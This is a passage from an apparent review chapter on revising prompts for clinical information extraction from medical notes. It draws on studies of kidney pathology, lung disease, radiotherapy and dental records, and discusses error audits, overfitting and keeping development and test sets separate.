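The ensemble missed 120 of the 190 items and did no better than the prompt without examples. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of the vote, but that can't fully explain it. The three prompts made 343 matches in total, so if no prompt matched the same reference item twice, at least 77 items must have appeared in two or more lists, yet the ensemble matched only 70. The grouping step probably lost some items too, perhaps by merging similar ones that should have stayed separate.

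## Revising the prompt from audited errors

An error audit lets a team correct misleading instructions in the prompt. A second pass or a vote leaves those instructions in place, so they will mislead the model again on the next note. In an audit, the team runs the prompt on a set of development notes, compares the output with the reference labels and classifies every discrepancy. It then changes the prompt or schema where the instructions caused the error, corrects the reference labels where the annotators made mistakes, and runs the whole set again.

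Revising a prompt from audited errors can be quick. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a study of breast cancer records, researchers developed their prompt in two days. They started with 10 cases, then used 20 for a round in which people sorted the errors and the language model analysed them and proposed changes. One refinement added the rule that a HER2 score of 2+ needs confirmation from a second kind of test.

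Fewer discrepancies do not necessarily mean a better prompt. Suppose a model returns "metformin 500 mg" for the invented note and the reference has only "metformin". The team can make this discrepancy disappear in four ways:

| Change | What the model returns afterwards |
|---|---|
| The prompt says to leave out doses | metformin |
| The schema gives the dose its own field | metformin, with 500 mg in the other field |
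| The reference now includes the dose | metformin 500 mg, as before |
| The scoring script accepts any overlap | metformin 500 mg, as before |

The score improves equally in all four cases, although the output changes in only two of them.

### Six cycles on kidney tumour reports

One of the most detailed accounts of the loop comes from the kidney cancer programme at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas. Hein, the lead author, describes the work in *Clinical NLP as a Socratic Seminar* (2025). The study appeared first as a preprint, *Prompts to Table*, and then in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The team used GPT-4o to extract diagnoses from pathology reports, along with each specimen's body site, procedure and tissue type. The team also used it to extract the results of immunohistochemistry tests, which stain tissue to show whether it contains particular proteins.

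The team refined the pipeline over six cycles on 152 reports. At the end, 14 of 1,413 items (0.99%) had a major error that the team attributed to the model. Treating the items as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.6% to 1.7%. Reports averaged about nine items, so if each error fell in a different report, about one report in eleven contained a major error.

Each discrepancy was labelled with its source (the model, the human annotation or the instructions), its severity and its context. Errors were major if they mattered clinically, such as "negative" instead of "positive", and minor if they did not, such as "positive, diffusely" instead of "diffuse positive". Recording source and severity separately helps a team decide what to do next. A major error caused by vague instructions needs a decision from a pathologist, while a minor error by the model may not be worth another line in the prompt.

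Error severity is useful for setting priorities, but telling the model which fields are most critical seems to do little. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), which used ultrasound reports on endometriosis, tested a prompt for gpt-oss-20b that named the seven most critical fields. Mean accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% for the generic prompt, a small difference given that the standard deviation between reports was more than 6 points.

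Many of the discrepancies in the kidney reports came from questions that the team had never settled. For example, they hadn't decided which procedure to record when a specimen came from a nephrectomy (removal of a kidney) but the report called it a "resection", or which result should take precedence when a report described the protein BAP-1 as both "Positive" and "Intact". Someone filling in the table by hand would have faced the same questions. The test results also came in so many wordings that the list of values became unmanageable, so the team replaced it with four short vocabularies. This change to the schema removed a source of disagreement that better wording in the prompt could hardly have fixed.

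Other errors required a change to the prompt's wording. A pathologist who writes "consistent with clear cell RCC" (renal cell carcinoma, the most common kidney cancer) is stating a diagnosis, but GPT-4o treated the phrase as expressing doubt, as it would in ordinary English. The team's pathologist explained the convention, and the team added it to the prompt.

The team had told the model to focus on the current specimen and not on past medical history, but the model then discarded information from the history section even when it was directly relevant to the current diagnosis. Hein calls this "malicious compliance". The model's written reasoning often showed how it had misread an instruction, which made it more useful for revising the prompt than the final answer alone.

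### What six cycles did not fix

The most persistent errors involved linking test results to specimens. When a report covered several specimens but did not name the one that the laboratory tested, the model copied the results to every specimen, even after the team added examples. Consultation reports from outside hospitals were especially difficult because the outside hospital's "Specimen B" could be "Specimen A" at UT Southwestern, with nothing in the text to connect the two. The model also missed results in reports with more than ten tests.

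These two problems probably need different remedies. A model might find more of the results if it received a long list in parts. But if a report doesn't say which specimen a result belongs to, no instruction can supply that information. The schema could allow "specimen not stated", so that the result stays in the table without a false link.

Of the 28 formatting discrepancies left in the final cycle, 15 were failures to change "diffusely" to "diffuse". The team suspects that the way GPT-4o divides text into tokens contributed, because "diffusely" becomes three tokens after a line break and two after a space. A single line of code could make this replacement instead.

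### Did the new prompts remove the errors?

The effect of revising the prompt can't be isolated from the final error rate, because the schema and the reference also changed during the six cycles. Hein acknowledges that the team revised its annotations several times as its understanding of the task developed, and that a score against a reference developed together with the pipeline measures something different from a score against an independent one.

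The team also measured the 0.99% on the same reports it had used to find and correct the errors. A rule written for one odd report will usually fix that report, whether or not it helps with others. A prompt can overfit in this way, just as a trained model can.

A larger validation partly answers the objection. The team ran the finished pipeline on 3,520 reports from its own institution, 2,297 of which had existing template data to compare with. Macro F1 was 0.99 for six tumour subtypes and 0.97 for metastasis. Hein's account reports the 0.99 as the score for all 3,520 reports, but 1,223 of them had no template data. Even if all 152 development reports were among the 2,297, they would make up less than 7%, so overfitting can't explain much of either score.

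But identifying subtype and metastasis doesn't require matching a test result to the right specimen, so the validation doesn't test the hardest part of the task. It also omits the first version of the prompt, which might have done nearly as well on these fields. The validation is therefore good evidence that the finished pipeline reliably identifies diagnoses at the hospital where the team built it, but weak evidence of how much the revisions helped.

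The team needed three more cycles to adapt the pipeline to 53 public breast cancer reports, where it reached 89% agreement with curated data. If those cycles used the same 53 reports, this figure is also a development score.

To isolate the effect of revising the prompt, a team would have to keep the first version. Once the guidelines are final, annotators can label new reports without seeing any model output, and the team can run the first and last prompts on those reports with the same schema.

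*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* compared errors under its first and last prompts on a fixed group of patients, though the task was summarizing newborns' hospital stays, not extraction. Omissions fell from 2.48 to 1.81 per patient. Contradictions stayed at about 0.095 per patient. Unsupported statements fell from 0.095 to 0.072 per patient, a difference that could be due to chance.

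*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports an improvement that came mostly from changes outside the prompt. Its extraction prompt worked on scripted consultations but failed on 19 of 57 recorded ones, in which actors played the patients. A second prompt with targeted fixes reduced the failures to 13. Without changing the prompt again, the researchers removed a misleading header from the input and added a deletion rule, which together reduced the failures to 4. They had decided in advance to stop after the second prompt and to report the final rate whatever it was, which limited the risk of overfitting.

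### Separate notes for the final test

*Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) describes a procedure for keeping development and testing separate. The team revises the prompt in small steps, using only development notes, and returns to the previous version if a change lowers the score. The criteria are probably too strict if most errors are false negatives, and probably too loose if most are false positives. When further changes stop helping, the team freezes the prompt and tests it on notes not used in development.

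The tutorial's example shows why the last step matters. The task was to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in synthetic notes on young emergency patients. GPT-4o wrote the 100 development notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 200 test notes. Saha and Edgcomb refined the prompt with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On the development notes, the prompt produced 5 false positives among 50 negative notes and no false negatives, an accuracy of 95%. On the test notes, Llama 3.2 had an accuracy of 65%, and its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 70 of the 100 negative notes.

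The tutorial uses Llama 3.2's 65% only to show that the larger Llama 3.3 does better, scoring 97.5% with the same prompt. The second generator's different writing style may have caused Llama 3.2's drop, and the two figures may come from different answer formats. Even so, the development score did not predict the drop. Real notes vary more than synthetic ones, so a hospital could see a larger drop.

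Llama 3.3 still made an error that the prompt specifically addressed. The prompt said to answer "no" only if the patient denied suicidal thoughts and the note described no self-injury. One of the notes it got wrong described a patient who had repeatedly burned their forearm with a lighter to cope with distress but denied wanting to die. The denial seems to have outweighed the described behaviour.

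Chen and colleagues used 10 development notes to refine 10 yes-or-no questions about interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs. A specialist revised the prompts three to five times, until GPT-4o answered every question correctly on those notes. On 100 other notes its accuracy fell to 95.5%, close to the 96.2% average of three specialists. Chen and colleagues think they could easily have prevented some of the errors if the 10 development notes had included more unusual cases.

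The reference in this study was more independent of the model than the one for the kidney reports, because the three specialists answered the same prompts without seeing the models' answers.

The revisions mostly added definitions. One prompt at first asked only whether the patient had the disease "as explicitly stated in the note". The final version kept that phrase but listed seven grounds for answering yes, including taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, two drugs for lung scarring. A drug therefore counted as evidence of a diagnosis, as metformin might for diabetes, but here the specialists had approved the inference. Another rule gave the assessment and plan priority when sections of a note conflicted.

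Even with such rules, the question about worsening respiratory symptoms remained the hardest, with an accuracy of roughly 80% to 90%. Many notes mentioned more coughing in the history but described the patient as "clinically stable" in the assessment, often because a clinician had copied text from an earlier visit.

Some errors fixed during development can return on new notes. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), a model answered questions about patient records under strict rules on format, citations and length. Its first attempt met all the rules in 85.9% of development cases but only 64.3% of test cases. Schema and citation errors did not recur on the test data. Almost all of the failures (94.9%) broke the word limits, and the test notes were longer than the development notes.

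### When development and test scores agree

Similar scores on the development and test sets are reassuring only if the references are equally good and the test set is large enough. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, used Llama 3.1 8B to fill up to 61 fields from German radiotherapy notes on patients with prostate cancer. The output matched the reference for 83.6% of entries from the 90 development patients and 83.8% from the 10 test patients.

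The team took the development reference from a research database and only spot-checked it, correcting errors they found while designing the prompt. For the test patients, a medical physicist checked every entry, and about 7.5% of the routine data needed changing. If a similar share of the development reference was wrong, the model's real accuracy on the development notes may have been well above 83.6%, and its accuracy could have dropped on the test notes even though the two scores were equal. The test score is also uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way because the test set has only 395 documented entries, and by more if errors cluster within patients.

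The averages also don't show how widely accuracy varied between fields. It was 100% for a few fields, including the study site, which was the same for every patient. It was 98% for the planned start of treatment but 17% for the date of the three-month ECOG score, a rating of how well a patient manages daily activities.

Missing reference entries explain some of the low scores for ECOG dates. Nachbar and colleagues checked 24 cases in which the database had no date for the baseline score but the model gave one. The note contained a date in 23 of them, and they count all 23 as dates the model found, but their table shows that the model's date was correct in only 14. When a reference field is empty, the annotator may have missed a date and the model may also have given the wrong one, and both errors need correcting.

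The model got dates wrong partly because a note can mention several, or give only a month and year. Defining the wanted date more exactly would probably help. The model also confused the clinical stage, which doctors assign before surgery, with the pathological stage, which depends on the removed tissue. The researchers suggest first checking whether the patient has had the prostate removed.

A larger model did not solve these problems. Llama 3.1 70B matched 82.2% of the development entries and 80% of the test entries. However, the team had developed the prompt for the 8B model, which may have put the 70B model at a disadvantage.

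### Models that revise their own prompts

Reviewing errors and rewriting instructions takes time, so some researchers let a model do both. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, tested this by extracting 19 types of item from dental notes, such as medications, allergies and gum disease diagnoses. Everything ran locally, so no patient text left the institution.

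Each model wrote 20 candidate prompts for every type of item, checked them against a list of criteria and revised them for up to five rounds. The system kept up to three prompts per type. If a majority of these prompts detected the item in a sentence, the system combined all the items that the prompts extracted. The researchers used 200 annotated notes for development and kept 1,000 others for the final test.

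To measure the value of error feedback, they compared prompts that a model had written from definitions and examples with prompts for which it had also seen its mistakes. Micro F1 on the 1,000 notes was as follows:

| Model | Without error feedback | With error feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.744 | 0.780 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.620 | 0.624 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.656 | 0.643 |
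| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.740 | 0.723 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.676 | 0.635 |

Feedback helped three models and harmed three, and the average change was slightly negative, although Chuang and colleagues describe the benefit as modest. The best model's gain of 0.036 could be due to chance. When the researchers had Qwen2.5 7B write new prompts three times under identical conditions and used a single prompt for each type, F1 ranged from 0.534 to 0.657. Combining several prompts probably reduces this variation, but nobody measured by how much. Revisions written by people can also have small effects. The error-based rules that Hu and colleagues wrote raised GPT-4's relaxed F1 on discharge summaries by only about one point.

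The self-written prompts also show clear overfitting. Here are the F1 scores of five prompts that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for finding medical conditions. The validation examples guided the revisions, and the test examples came from other sentences in the same 200 notes.

| Prompt | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 17 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 18 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 19 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
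| 20 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The prompt with the lowest validation score did best on the test examples. Prompt 19 was nearly useless on the test set, where its recall was 0.05, down from 0.84 on the validation set. The test set had a much higher proportion of sentences without the item, but that can lower only precision, so it doesn't explain the drop in recall. The validation set had few positive examples, so a prompt could score well by fitting those few.

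The models' self-evaluations were also too optimistic. Qwen2.5 14B had an F1 of 0.884 on test examples from the development notes but 0.780 on the 1,000 separate notes. The self-evaluations still ranked the ten models in nearly the same order as the final test, so they were useful for choosing a model.

Automatic revision does not always overfit this badly. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) used an automatic optimizer, GEPA, to revise prompts for finding mistakes in clinical notes. GEPA revised the prompts on one dataset, and in most cases they improved results even more on a second. With the original prompts, models reported far too many mistakes. Qwen3-32B, for example, flagged 76.2% of the correct notes in one test set. With the new prompts, models raised far fewer false alarms but missed slightly more real mistakes. Very small models seemed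 more likely to get prompts that worked only on the first dataset.

Chuang and colleagues got a larger gain from training than from error feedback. Fine-tuning raised the recall of Qwen2.5 14B from 0.762 to 0.895 but lowered its precision from 0.798 to 0.616. Further training to prefer the correct annotations over its own wrong answers raised precision to 0.948 and F1 to 0.864, though it lowered recall to 0.794. The same training reduced the F1 of Gemma 2 9B to 0.020.

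After training, the two best models found clearly stated items reliably and made most of their remaining errors where the meaning depended on context. They confused a patient's illnesses with those of relatives, allergies with current medications, and a dentist's advice with what the patient did at home. They also made errors on abbreviations and fragmented sentences. These errors arose partly because the system processed one sentence at a time, which sometimes separated a phrase from the words that explained it. Giving the model a longer passage would probably prevent more of the errors caused by this separation than revising the prompt again.
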